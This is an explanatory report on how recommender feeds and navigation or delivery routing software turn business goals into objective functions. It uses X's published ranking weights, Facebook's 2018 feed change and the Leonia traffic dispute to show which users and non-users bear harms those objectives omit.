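# How recommender and routing software is given its objectives, and who bears the harm those objectives leave out

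## What these systems optimise, and whom they affect

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, products, songs or videos, from a large stock and ranks them for a particular person. Social networks, shops and streaming services run recommenders. Routing software chooses a driver's path through a road network or the order of a courier's stops. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze use it, as do the systems that plan deliveries and dispatch drivers.

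*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies and grouped feeds, online shops and navigation services together as software that suggests items or solutions to people based on their preferences or requests. For each of these, a company has to turn what it wants into a quantity that a computer can calculate, and whatever the company leaves out of the calculation has no influence on the result.

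### How a feed and a route come about

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large platform may hold billions of items. No computer can examine each of them closely in the time it takes to load a screen, so the system first makes a fast, crude selection of candidates, usually a few hundred according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

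The social network X has published a description of its "For You" feed that shows what happens before and after that step. According to X (2026), the software gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and adds posts from strangers that match the person's past behaviour. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by authors the person has blocked. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that the person will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, sharing it, lingering over it, muting its author or reporting it. The software combines these probabilities into one score, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and sorts the posts by score. It then does a final check for spam and gore and shows the person the posts at the top of the list.

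Recorded behaviour of this kind (clicks, replies, watch time, return visits) is called engagement, and predicting it is the core of almost every large social media feed. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reduces the method to one question: how did people similar to this user respond to posts similar to this one? The predictions are often wrong. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are useful across millions of viewers, but much less useful for any one of them.

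Routing software works from a map of junctions and road segments. Each segment has a value, typically the minutes it takes to drive, and the software finds the route with the lowest total. Delivery-planning software similarly searches for the order of stops with the lowest total.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, used the map of Leonia, New Jersey, as an example. Leonia is a small town beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge into New York. Their map had 251 junctions and 661 road segments, and they estimated that a car needs about four minutes to cross the town. They did not know how Waze works internally, so they assumed the simplest possible rule, that the app sends cars through the town when that is quicker than the highway. Under that rule, Waze directs drivers heading for the bridge through Leonia only when highway traffic slows below about 31 miles an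 hour.

### Four terms

The *objective function* is the quantity that the software makes as large or as small as it can. A shopper who wants the cheapest possible week of groceries minimises the total at the till, and the software in the Leonia example minimises minutes of driving. The choice of objective strongly affects the output. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that people break off intense experiences, good or bad, sooner than mild ones, and that platforms which maximise viewing time, such as YouTube, therefore tend to recommend low-intensity material. This reason for favouring mild material would not apply to a feed that maximised comments.

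A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. A school that wants its pupils to understand history looks at their exam marks, but a pupil with a good memory can get good marks without understanding the subject. Similarly, the makers of early news recommenders wanted to show people valuable articles, but counted an article as valuable if the reader clicked on its headline. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between what readers click on and what is valuable to them.

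A *constraint* is a limit that the software may not cross, however much the objective would gain. X's feed applies one to blocked authors, removing their posts before any scoring takes place. The feed handles likely complaints within the score, where each prediction has a *weight* that sets how much it counts. The predicted chance that a person will report a post has a negative weight, so it lowers the post's score, but enough predicted likes can raise the score again. A company that says it "takes account of" a harm could mean either treatment.

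An *externality* is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. If a man pays a gardener to clear his leaves with a blower at seven on a Sunday morning, and the noise costs a neighbour two hours of sleep, the gardener's fee does not account for that loss. Kulynych and colleagues extend the term to include serious repercussions for users. The narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes people who used the service from those who never did. Under this definition, harm to users that the objective leaves out is still an omission, but it isn't an externality.

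### Four parties, in two cases

The *designer* builds the software and decides which objectives it offers. The *operator* runs it as a service and chooses the objective and the settings. One company often does both, but X released its feed code under an open licence, so another firm could operate a feed that X designed. A *user* receives the recommendations or routes. A *non-user* is affected by them without receiving them.

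In an invented but ordinary example, a fifteen-year-old watches short videos in bed on a school night. If the app is TikTok, the same company designs and operates it. Moehring and colleagues give TikTok's two key metrics as retention, meaning that people keep coming back, and time spent. The teenager is the user. The non-users affected are the parent who has to get the teenager up at seven, the teacher whose pupil dozes in class, and perhaps a younger brother who shares the bedroom and can see the light from the screen.

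If a feed is optimised for time spent, a video watched at half past midnight raises its score, and the viewer's lost sleep doesn't lower that score unless somebody has added a term that stands for sleep. Moehring and colleagues list compulsive use and lost sleep among the harms that can come from using a product as a whole, even when none of the individual items is objectionable. They also say that outside researchers lack much of the data, and the chance to run realistic experiments, that they would need to study such effects properly. The example shows how a feed could do harm that its objective doesn't measure, but not how often this happens.

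The teenager hardly chose the objective. Many apps offer settings, but at a 2020 Partnership on AI workshop, people who run recommenders estimated that only one or two percent of users ever adjust them. People who make the videos are users when they scroll their own feeds, but non-users with respect to everyone else's. A change in how those feeds are ranked can wipe out a creator's audience even if she never receives a recommendation herself.

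The second case, Leonia again, is real. Commuters had cut through the town's main road for years before navigation apps existed. The apps brought more of them and, when the main roads filled up, sent them down residential side streets. BTPM NPR's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) reports the mayor's figures that about 4,000 cars used to enter the town in the morning and evening rush hours, and 12,000 when there was a tie-up at the bridge. One resident said it sometimes took her ten or fifteen minutes to get out of her driveway. The mayor gave those figures during a legal fight, and they don't separate traffic caused by the apps from traffic caused by the bridge. But nobody seems to have disputed that the cars were there. Waze said in a statement that the spread of congestion over roads "big and small" was a universal problem, older than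 GPS apps.

Waze, which Google bought in 2013, is both designer and operator here. The commuter is the user. The woman in the driveway, who gains nothing from the commuter's quicker trip to Manhattan, is a non-user. This is true even if she has Waze on her own phone, because the roles depend on the journey.

Leonia's response shows how little control non-users have. The mayor told BTPM NPR that the apps could drop the town's streets only if the maps showed them as restricted. Since the town could not get its residents' time into the objective, it could only supply a constraint. In January 2018, it closed 60 side streets at peak hours to everyone except residents and people with business in town, with fines of up to $200. Traffic went back to the main roads, and Waze welcomed the change.

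A lawyer named Jacqueline Rosa then sued the town, arguing among other things that it was pushing cars into neighbouring towns' streets, and the state joined the suit. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), the court declared the ordinances void that August because they affected a state road and the town had never obtained the state transport department's approval. According to CBS News, the town had to take down its signs and notify Waze and the other apps, which were still showing the streets as off-limits. Within three weeks Leonia passed revised ordinances, one of which again needed the department's consent. If Rosa was right about the neighbouring towns, Leonia's remedy moved part of the burden to other non-users, who had even less say in the matter.

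Some effects are easy to miss because they appear only when customers are considered together. Pappalardo and colleagues describe an experiment at a large North American retailer in which recommendations led individual customers to buy a wider range of films. An analyst who checked customers one at a time would have reported an improvement, but total sales became less varied because the software steered everyone towards the same extra titles.

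### Failing at an objective, and succeeding at an incomplete one

Navigation software also goes wrong in a much simpler way, by failing at its own objective. Hogg (2024), in *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council*, reported that the council wrote to the two companies after their navigation kept sending vehicles down a flight of steps. Kast and Oldani (2026), in *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*, covered a similar complaint in Michigan. A car can't use a flight of steps, so the error serves the driver as badly as the people who live nearby. The US government, in *How to Report a Mapping Problem Affecting GPS Devices, Apps, and Maps*, gives the standard repair, advising people whose property has become a thoroughfare to send a correction to each of the map companies. That may take patience (the man in Southfield says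 he can't get it to stop), but nobody gains from leaving the error in place.

Leonia had no error to report, because the streets were real, cars could lawfully use them, and the way through town could well be quicker at rush hour. Measured by driving time, the app was working well. A company reviewing its own records would probably find the flight of steps sooner or later, because drivers would stop, turn round and arrive late, but the same records would show the routes through Leonia as saving time.

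Feeds and advertisements show the same pattern. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains why pictures of earwax and toenail fungus turn up in online advertising. Hardly anyone clicks on advertisements, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advertisement as a success and does not record the disgust of the others.

Kulynych and colleagues borrow two terms for this from the software theorist Michael Jackson. A *specification* describes what the machine has to do, and a *requirement* describes what should be true in the world once the machine is running. A program can fully meet its specification without meeting the requirement, which is roughly the case of the clicked headline. It can also meet a requirement that leaves out some of the people involved, which is closer to the Leonia case.

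Whether a case counts as a failure or a success depends on what one takes the objective to be. Clickbait is a failure if the objective is the company's stated aim of keeping customers happy, but a success if it is the number of clicks its software maximises. The quantity in the software is the better yardstick because it determines which post or street comes first. Operators can also change it. For example, a Google research team sent a small share of Maps drivers in ten US cities on different routes to spread the traffic, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

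The rest of this report covers software that meets its objective when the objective leaves something out. It begins with how companies write objectives for feeds and routes, then turns to how to find what those objectives omit and measure who is harmed. The later sections cover how responsibility is divided, in principle and in the courts, how to audit a running system, and how to change an objective and check that the change helped.

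## Turning a business goal into a ranking formula

A social network earns most of its money from advertisements, but its software can't rank posts by revenue, because an ordinary post earns nothing directly. Somebody has to break the goal of making money down into things a computer can predict about one person and one post. This takes several steps, usually with different people deciding at each, and the process leaves out some of what the company or its users care about.

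### From revenue to recorded behaviour

Executives choose the headline metric, the number the company uses to judge its feed from week to week. Revenue is a poor choice because it rises before Christmas and falls when advertisers cut their budgets, even if the feed hasn't changed. Minutes of use, or the number of people who come back each day, respond much faster to changes in the feed, and executives can check past records to see whether those numbers tend to rise with revenue. But twenty minutes spent laughing at friends' jokes adds as much to total minutes of use as twenty minutes spent hunting for a sister's wedding photographs.

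A headline metric describes a whole service, so engineers next pick behaviours that software can predict for a single post. They can only pick from what the app records, and they favour actions common enough to give a model plenty of examples. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because it had far more viewing records than ratings. They also cite leaked documents from TikTok, whose formula combined the chances that a viewer will play, like and comment on a video with the expected playing time. These all happen inside the app, so the formula has no term for what a viewer does elsewhere, such as repeating a false rumour from the video.

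### The value model

Engineers then combine the predictions into one score. The usual formula, called a value model, multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Suppose a feed predicts three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10 and a report to the moderators a weight of −100. It has to rank two posts for one viewer. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B is an insult aimed at a local politician.

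| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (photograph) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| Post B (insult) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0010 | 0.25 |

The photograph gets 0.10 from likes and 0.10 from replies, and loses 0.02 for the risk of a report, for a total of 0.18. The insult gets 0.05 from likes and 0.30 from replies, and loses 0.10 for the risk of a report, for a total of 0.25. The insult therefore ranks first, although this viewer is half as likely to like it as the photograph and five times as likely to report it.

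If the company halves the reply weight to 5, the photograph scores 0.13 and the insult 0.10, so the photograph ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 6.5. The company could also put the photograph first by leaving the reply weight alone and making the report weight more negative than −187.5. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either change, or to rank the photograph first at all. Neither change adds a term for harm to the politician. The formula counts the chance that this viewer will report the post, which may have little to do with how much the post hurts him.

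Staff usually set these weights by hand. According to Milli and colleagues, they rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Automated alternatives exist, but a plain weighted sum is something staff can understand and adjust. If the feed fills up with quarrels, for example, they can lower the weight on replies.

### Filters, and the test that decides a launch

Some rules are not part of the sum. Before scoring anything, X drops posts more than 48 hours old and posts containing words that the viewer has muted, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the company's published code. Other rules depend on the audience. A post that X's software has labelled as spam may stay visible to the author's followers but never be recommended to strangers. Policy staff and lawyers often write such rules, rather than ranking engineers, and the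 rules work only as well as the software that applies the labels. An author whose harmless post is mislabelled may notice only that new readers have stopped arriving.

The company then tries the new formula in an A/B test. For example, a team that wants to halve the reply weight gives the new version to a random 1% of users, keeps another random 1% on the old one, and compares the two groups after two weeks. If the headline metric goes up, the company normally launches the change, unless a guardrail metric, such as the number of reports or the number of people who delete the app, has worsened enough for somebody to stop it. Managers decide how much worsening is enough before the test, or sometimes after it.

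A well-run test of this kind is good evidence about what it measures. But a two-week test won't detect a harm that takes six months to build up, or harm to people outside both groups, such as the parents and teachers of a teenager who loses sleep. It also can't show how newspapers will write once everybody has the new formula, because a newspaper with 99% of its readers on the old one has no reason to write differently for the other 1%.

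### X's published weights

X is the best-documented case because it has published its weights twice, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. That formula covered ten behaviours. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

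PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code of a new system within seven days and to do so again every four weeks. X released the code on 20 January without the working weights. An update in May made some of the system's structure clearer. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that X's new machine-learning model had replaced the hand-tuned sum, but found that the sum was still there, with 22 weighted actions. X published the weights on 13 August.

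The table compares the two releases with a reading of the code from early December. The 2023 figures come from the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the old formula, and from Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*. Antipov lists the August figures. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

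| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | not listed |
| Reply | 13.5 (75 if the author responds) | 5 | 20 between people who follow each other |
| Share by copying the link | not in the formula | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one term with block and mute) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. People misread them almost at once. Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today similarly passed on a reading in which each reply or share earns a post a fixed number of points. X added a note to the code the next day to correct the misreading. According to the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.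 So for every 0.5 that the like term adds to an average post's score, the report term subtracts less than 0.234, even though −234 is by far the heaviest of the August weights.

A large weight may therefore mean that X values an action highly, or only that the action is rare. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an online guide to the formula, notes that the code explicitly gives rarity as a reason for the size of the weights. To know what X values, a reader would need the typical probability of each action as well as its weight.

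The ratios between weights also matter more than the numbers themselves, since doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged. Mick reports that "not interested" now counts more heavily against a post, and its weight did grow from −43.2 to −55.72. But the weight of a like grew faster, so offsetting one predicted "not interested" took 86 predicted likes in August and just under 79 in December. The "not interested" weight grew by exactly 10% in late September, another 10% in mid-October, a tiny amount in early November, and then 5%. That looks like people making small changes and checking the results, which would fit the account of staff setting weights by test and judgement.

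X's August weights would reverse the ranking in the worked example. With 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, and no other terms, the photograph scores about 0.05 and the insult about −0.06. But that insult draws one report for every fifty likes, far above X's average. If viewers reported it only once for every thousand likes, it would score 0.16 and rank first again. A formula like this can hold back posts that people report, but it does much less about posts that only provoke angry replies.

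404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke). He was responding to a study of 715 American users, also described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The study found that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on what people saw next. Bier said that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by fifteen for posts by friends and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The remedy is plausible, because the old formula gave all replies the same credit, although a reply to a stranger is more likely to be part of a quarrel than a reply to a friend.

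After the weighted sum, X adjusts the scores again. Each further post by the same author counts for half as much as the one before, down to a floor of a quarter, and posts by strangers count for three quarters of their score. In the original worked example, a stranger's insult would still outscore the friend's post after this discount, by 0.1875 to 0.18. New posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers could be lifted to around fifteenth place in the feed. X also ignores reports and other complaints from people who didn't see the post in their home feed, so a group can't lower a post's ranking by sharing a link to it and reporting it together.

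All this describes the published code. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether X's servers run the same code with the same numbers.

### Two ways to choose weights

Adjusting the weights works only if the people doing it can tell better results from worse, and if they judge by engagement, they will end up with weights that produce engagement. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to avoid this problem on Twitter. They treat value as psychologists treat intelligence, as something that nobody can observe directly but that affects what people do. They assume that each recommended tweet either had value for the person who saw it or didn't, and they estimate the probability that it did from everything the person did with it. This probability then replaces the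 weighted sum as the score.

The method needs one action whose meaning the designers fix in advance, which they call an anchor. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that somebody who presses it almost certainly doesn't value the tweet. They then judge other actions by how often people also press the button. Suppose people press it on 2% of the tweets they don't value and almost never on the ones they do. If they pressed it on 1% of the tweets they clicked on, then about half of those tweets had no value to them. If they pressed it on only 0.1% of the tweets they retweeted, then about 5% of those had no value to them, so a retweet is a much better sign of value than a click.

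But nobody can look up the 2%, so Milli and colleagues estimate it by comparing tweets that Twitter sent out at random with tweets that its algorithm picked. They assume that people valued more of the picked tweets. If, to use invented figures, people valued 30% of the random tweets and 60% of the picked ones, and opened 16% of the random tweets and 22% of the picked ones, then solving two equations with two unknowns gives the rates: people open 30% of the tweets they value and 10% of those they don't. Once the designers know how people behave towards each kind of tweet, they can work out how often people press the button for each.

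But the designers guessed the 30% and the 60%. If they had guessed 90% for the picked batch, the same data would have given 23% and 13%, and opening a tweet would look like much weaker evidence. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic. They also point out that if the algorithm has been trained for years to attract clicks, people will click more on what it picks for reasons unrelated to value.

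The method, run on data from millions of Twitter users, ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click. Two years later, Twitter's published formula gave a reply 13.5 times the weight of a repost. Part of that gap may be a correction for rarity, so it doesn't prove that Twitter had its priorities backwards, but it does suggest that the weights tracked something other than value to the reader. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* offers the guess that Twitter favored replies because conversations keep people on the site, where they see more advertisements.

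*Choosing the Right Weights* keeps the ordinary weighted sum and proposes three criteria for deciding which behaviours deserve a large weight. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more often people perform the behaviour on items they would value on reflection than on items they would value less. For example, people click on both good and bad articles but mostly give likes to the good ones, so a like is more faithful than a click. *Noise* is the error in the software's predictions of the behaviour, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for content creators to inflate the behaviour artificially.

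If nobody is gaming the system, the weight that serves the user best is proportional to an action's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. If likes are twice as faithful as clicks but their prediction errors have four times the variance, a like should get half the weight of a click. Giving likes the most weight because they are more meaningful would serve users worse, since the software predicts them badly and its errors would make the feed's order more random.

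In the model, gaming the ranking harms producers but not users. Two producers compete for the top place, and each can put effort into, say, a clickbait headline. Both end up putting in the same amount, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is as likely to come first as it was before. The producers have wasted their effort, so the platform should favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate, but only for the producers' sake.

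This last conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each item's true value is fixed. If a newspaper learns to write for angry replies, its journalism may well get worse, and its readers then lose. X acts as if gaming matters. Mick reports that since November its code has included labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. He adds that, according to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. He could not confirm that the final switch was on, but he thought it probably was.

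Milli and colleagues also tried their criteria on about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users by their measure also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality websites, although neither was a goal of the formula. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a calculation on past data, and publishers could have adapted to the new weights in a live feed.

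### When people do what they would rather not

Both methods assume that some recorded action shows what people value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how the record as a whole can mislead, even when a platform sincerely wants its users to be happy. In their model, each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. A user acting on impulse chooses whatever appeals at the moment, while a user thinking ahead weighs time on the app against everything else they could be doing. The platform sees only what the user does, not which set of preferences led to it.

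A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. A man opens a video app to see his friends' news, and the first video is worth 5 points to him on reflection. Each further video takes away 1 point because he would rather have gone to bed, but after every video there is some chance that impulse makes him watch another. If the chance is 50%, he watches two videos on average and gains 4 points. The company then improves its recommendations and the chance rises to 80%, so he averages five videos and gains only 1 point. At 90% he averages ten videos and loses 4 points, and after a few such evenings he deletes the app.

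The company's chart would show two videos, then five, then ten, then none. The results of an A/B test run while the chance was rising from 50% to 80% would have favored a launch. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the general form of this pattern, in which engagement climbs steadily while the user gets less and less out of it, until he quits. But engagement can also rise because the content has become better in the user's own considered judgement, and then everybody gains. In their model, the effect on the user depends on what kind of change in the content raised engagement, which can't be determined from a count of videos watched.

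The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how many people are in this man's position. It also gives priority to the preferences he has when he plans ahead, and one could object that people sometimes regret an evening they thoroughly enjoyed. Still, it shows why a deliberate signal such as "See less often" is useful but limited. Pressing the button takes a moment's thought, so it probably reflects considered preferences better than another minute of watching does. But it applies to one post at a time, and the man might object to having watched ten videos without objecting to any one of them.

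### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook changed its objective for a similar reason in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and to find that time more valuable. The company also had a commercial motive. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents that the company was worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

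The new metric had to express "meaningful" as a number. Hagey and Horwitz report that a like counted for one point and a substantial comment for thirty, with adjustments for how closely the two people were connected. A comment takes more effort than a like, and a long exchange between sisters is surely more meaningful than a thumbs-up, but the metric also rewarded substantial comments made in furious arguments under news stories.

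Jonah Peretti, who ran the media company BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive posts spread and so rewarding people for making them. *Choosing the Right Weights* quotes a leaked internal document in which Facebook's researchers reported that European political parties felt forced to be more negative, and that this was pulling them towards more extreme positions. This is the parties' own account, and politicians have reasons to blame the algorithm for their tone. Even so, they describe a response that a short A/B test can't detect.

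Facebook also gave its emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that company data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active on the site as before, so the extra weight had contributed to these harms for years without increasing activity.

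Facebook was less willing to act when doing so would lower its metric for meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz describe a proposal to remove the boost given to posts that were predicted to be reshared down a long chain of people. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the metric. By then Facebook treated the metric, which was supposed to represent people's wellbeing, as a goal in itself, and staff who wanted to reduce a harm had to show that the metric would not fall.

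### Buying an objective from a vendor

Most shops and news sites rent a recommender from a cloud company and choose from the objectives it offers instead of writing their own formula. In 2025, Google's documentation for its retail recommender, Vertex AI Search for commerce, listed three objectives: clicks, conversions (in practice, the chance that a customer puts the item in the basket) and, for the panel that suggests products to buy together, revenue per order. Clicks were the default for the standard "recommended for you" panel.

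The choice of objective can greatly affect which products a shop promotes. A garden shop that optimises for clicks may end up promoting a flame-throwing weed killer that many people look at but few buy. Optimising for conversions would favour gloves, and optimising for revenue would favour lawnmowers. None of the three objectives accounts for returns, such as a lawnmower sent back because it is too big for the customer's lawn. A marketing manager probably chooses the objective from a drop-down menu, based on her sales target for that quarter. The vendor's engineers have already decided which behaviours the software predicts and how it combines them.

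Amazon's rival product, Personalize, gave the operator more freedom. According to its documentation, the operator could choose any numerical property of the items, such as profit margin, and have the software favour items with high values, setting the strength of the preference to low, medium or high. That setting is a weight, although the operator picks a word instead of a number. The garden shop could use it to promote its most profitable mowers, or it could score each product by how rarely customers return it and put that score in the objective instead.

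## Turning a business goal into a route

A route's score is a sum, like a feed's, but it adds up mostly the minutes and money spent along a road instead of predictions about a viewer. Measuring in time and money makes it fairly easy to see whose losses are missing.

### From a map to the cheapest path

Navigation software stores the road network as a graph, meaning a set of points with connections between them. Google and the Chinese navigation app Amap both make each stretch of road a point and each permitted turn from one stretch into the next a connection. The more obvious design makes junctions the points and streets the connections, but a single delay for the whole junction would hide the fact that a left turn across traffic can take much longer than driving straight on.

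The software then needs to estimate how long each stretch of road will take when the car reaches it, which may be forty minutes into the trip. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, explains that Google combines live speeds from drivers' phones with records of past traffic. On one Californian freeway, for example, cars usually travel at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning but only 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The software may therefore direct a driver who asks for a route at three in the afternoon away from a freeway that is still clear.

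Once every stretch and turn has been given a number, a search procedure finds the route with the lowest total. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the classic procedure in 1959. It works outwards from the starting point, always extending the partial route with the lowest total so far. The first complete route it selects is guaranteed to have the lowest total, provided that no number is negative. This guarantee holds whatever the numbers stand for, so the choice of whose interests count is made entirely in setting them.

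### Tolls, fuel and farm tracks

Minimizing travel time alone can produce poor routes. To avoid sending a family car down a farm track to save ninety seconds, a designer can add a penalty for unpaved roads, so that a track that takes four minutes to drive might count as seven. Money can also be converted into minutes once somebody decides what a minute is worth. At 30 cents a minute, a $3 bridge toll counts as ten extra minutes. Google says drivers can also tell Maps that they prefer to avoid tolls, highways or ferries, which leaves the designer less to guess.

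When a driver turns on the fuel-saving option, Google Maps factors in fuel consumption along with traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. But it recommends the most fuel-efficient route only if that route arrives at roughly the same time as the fastest one, according to Google's help pages. Arrival time therefore works almost as a constraint, and fuel matters only among the routes that meet it.

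Google's *Get an eco-friendly route* includes a sample trip from Hartford, Connecticut, to Providence, Rhode Island. The default route is 139 kilometres long, takes 90 minutes and uses 11.0 litres of petrol. The fuel-efficient route is 22 kilometres shorter and uses 9.6 litres, 13% less, but takes 3.7 minutes longer. With petrol at a dollar a litre, the driver would save about $24 for each extra hour on the road.

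Using less fuel benefits the driver and happens to lower emissions, so this option also helps people outside the car. But a family living beside the shorter road has one more car passing the house, and neither travel time nor fuel use accounts for that.

### Learning the costs from drivers' trips

Someone who sets penalties by hand has to guess how much drivers dislike each kind of road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers estimated this from trips instead. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain what people do.

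The software first gives each road a weight based on travel time and hand-set penalties. It then finds low-weight routes for a recorded trip and compares them with the route the driver took. It lowers the weight of the roads the driver used and raises the weight of roads that appear only in its own routes. The researchers repeated this across 110 million trips from two weeks of driving and riding. The weights depended on features such as travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type, and the largest version also had a separate correction for every connection in the graph.

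The researchers measured how often the route the software ranked best exactly matched the one the driver took. In the worldwide test for cars, the fastest route matched 39% of trips. Adding hand-set penalties raised this to 43%, and using the learned weights raised it to 50%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine cities, the learned weights raised it from 45% to 56%. Drivers evidently care about more than speed, though half of the car trips still differed from the predicted route at some point.

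In Nottingham, England, Google's map had marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed and the alternative route was long and narrow. The software learned from drivers' trips that the road was usable and became more likely to route people along it. This correction was useful, but the same process would also favor a quiet residential street if drivers liked cutting through it, because the data include drivers' choices but not residents' opinions.

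The data is also partly circular, because the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and many of them were probably following Google's earlier suggestions. The researchers tried to remove poor routes, but they acknowledge that the software will still learn some preferences that users don't have.

Google does not appear to have published a successor to this method, but newer systems learn from individuals as well as from drivers in general. *Waze's latest update is all about Gemini* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Waze began to remember each driver's preferences on 13 July 2026. Waze's *Get personalized navigation* explains that the app learns from the routes a driver rejects as well as those they choose, and that the feature is on by default. For example, it may learn that a driver prefers main roads to back streets, which benefits the people on the back streets only as long as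 the driver keeps that preference.

The most detailed recent account is *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Amap, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. It describes a system that calculates new road weights for each request, using the driver's history and the circumstances of the trip. Only the weights are new, since the system still searches with Dijkstra's method, which finds the route with the lowest total weight. The system cuts the map to about 5% of its original size, finds a route, and then recalculates the weights to find alternatives.

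Wang and colleagues define a good route as one that overlaps with the route the person drove. They score it by dividing the length of road the two routes share by the total length they cover, counting shared road once. If both routes are ten kilometres long and share eight, the score is 8 divided by 12, or 67%. In a week-long A/B test with 30 million users in each group, the best score among the routes offered rose from 91.1% to 91.6%, which Wang and colleagues call the largest gain in a year. The share of users who left the recommended route fell from 15.33% to 15.15%.

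Under this measure, a mediocre suggestion gets a perfect score if the driver follows it. A school street also scores the same as a main road, provided that the driver was willing to use both.

### Pricing a van's working day

Delivery companies state their objectives more openly, because they have to enter them into planning software. With Google's Route Optimization API, for example, a company submits a list of orders, vehicles and costs, and gets back a plan that assigns the orders to vehicles and sequences them. Google, as the designer, decides which kinds of cost the service accepts, and the delivery company, as the operator, sets the amounts.

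Google's *Cost model* uses the example of a dog daycare business that collects dogs from their homes by van. The owner pays the driver $27 an hour. Petrol costs 8 cents a kilometre, and air conditioning for the dogs costs $2.50 for each hour the van is moving. Using the van costs a fixed $30 a day, and each dog left behind adds a penalty, which represents the discount the customer receives.

Suppose that collecting one more dog, a spaniel on the edge of town, would add 12 kilometres, half an hour of driving and ten minutes at the door. The driver would cost $18.00, petrol $0.96 and air conditioning $1.25, for a total of $20.21. The service skips an order when serving it costs more than the penalty for skipping it. Google's example gives the penalty as 10 in one place and 40 in two others. The van would collect the spaniel if the penalty were 40, but not if it were 10.

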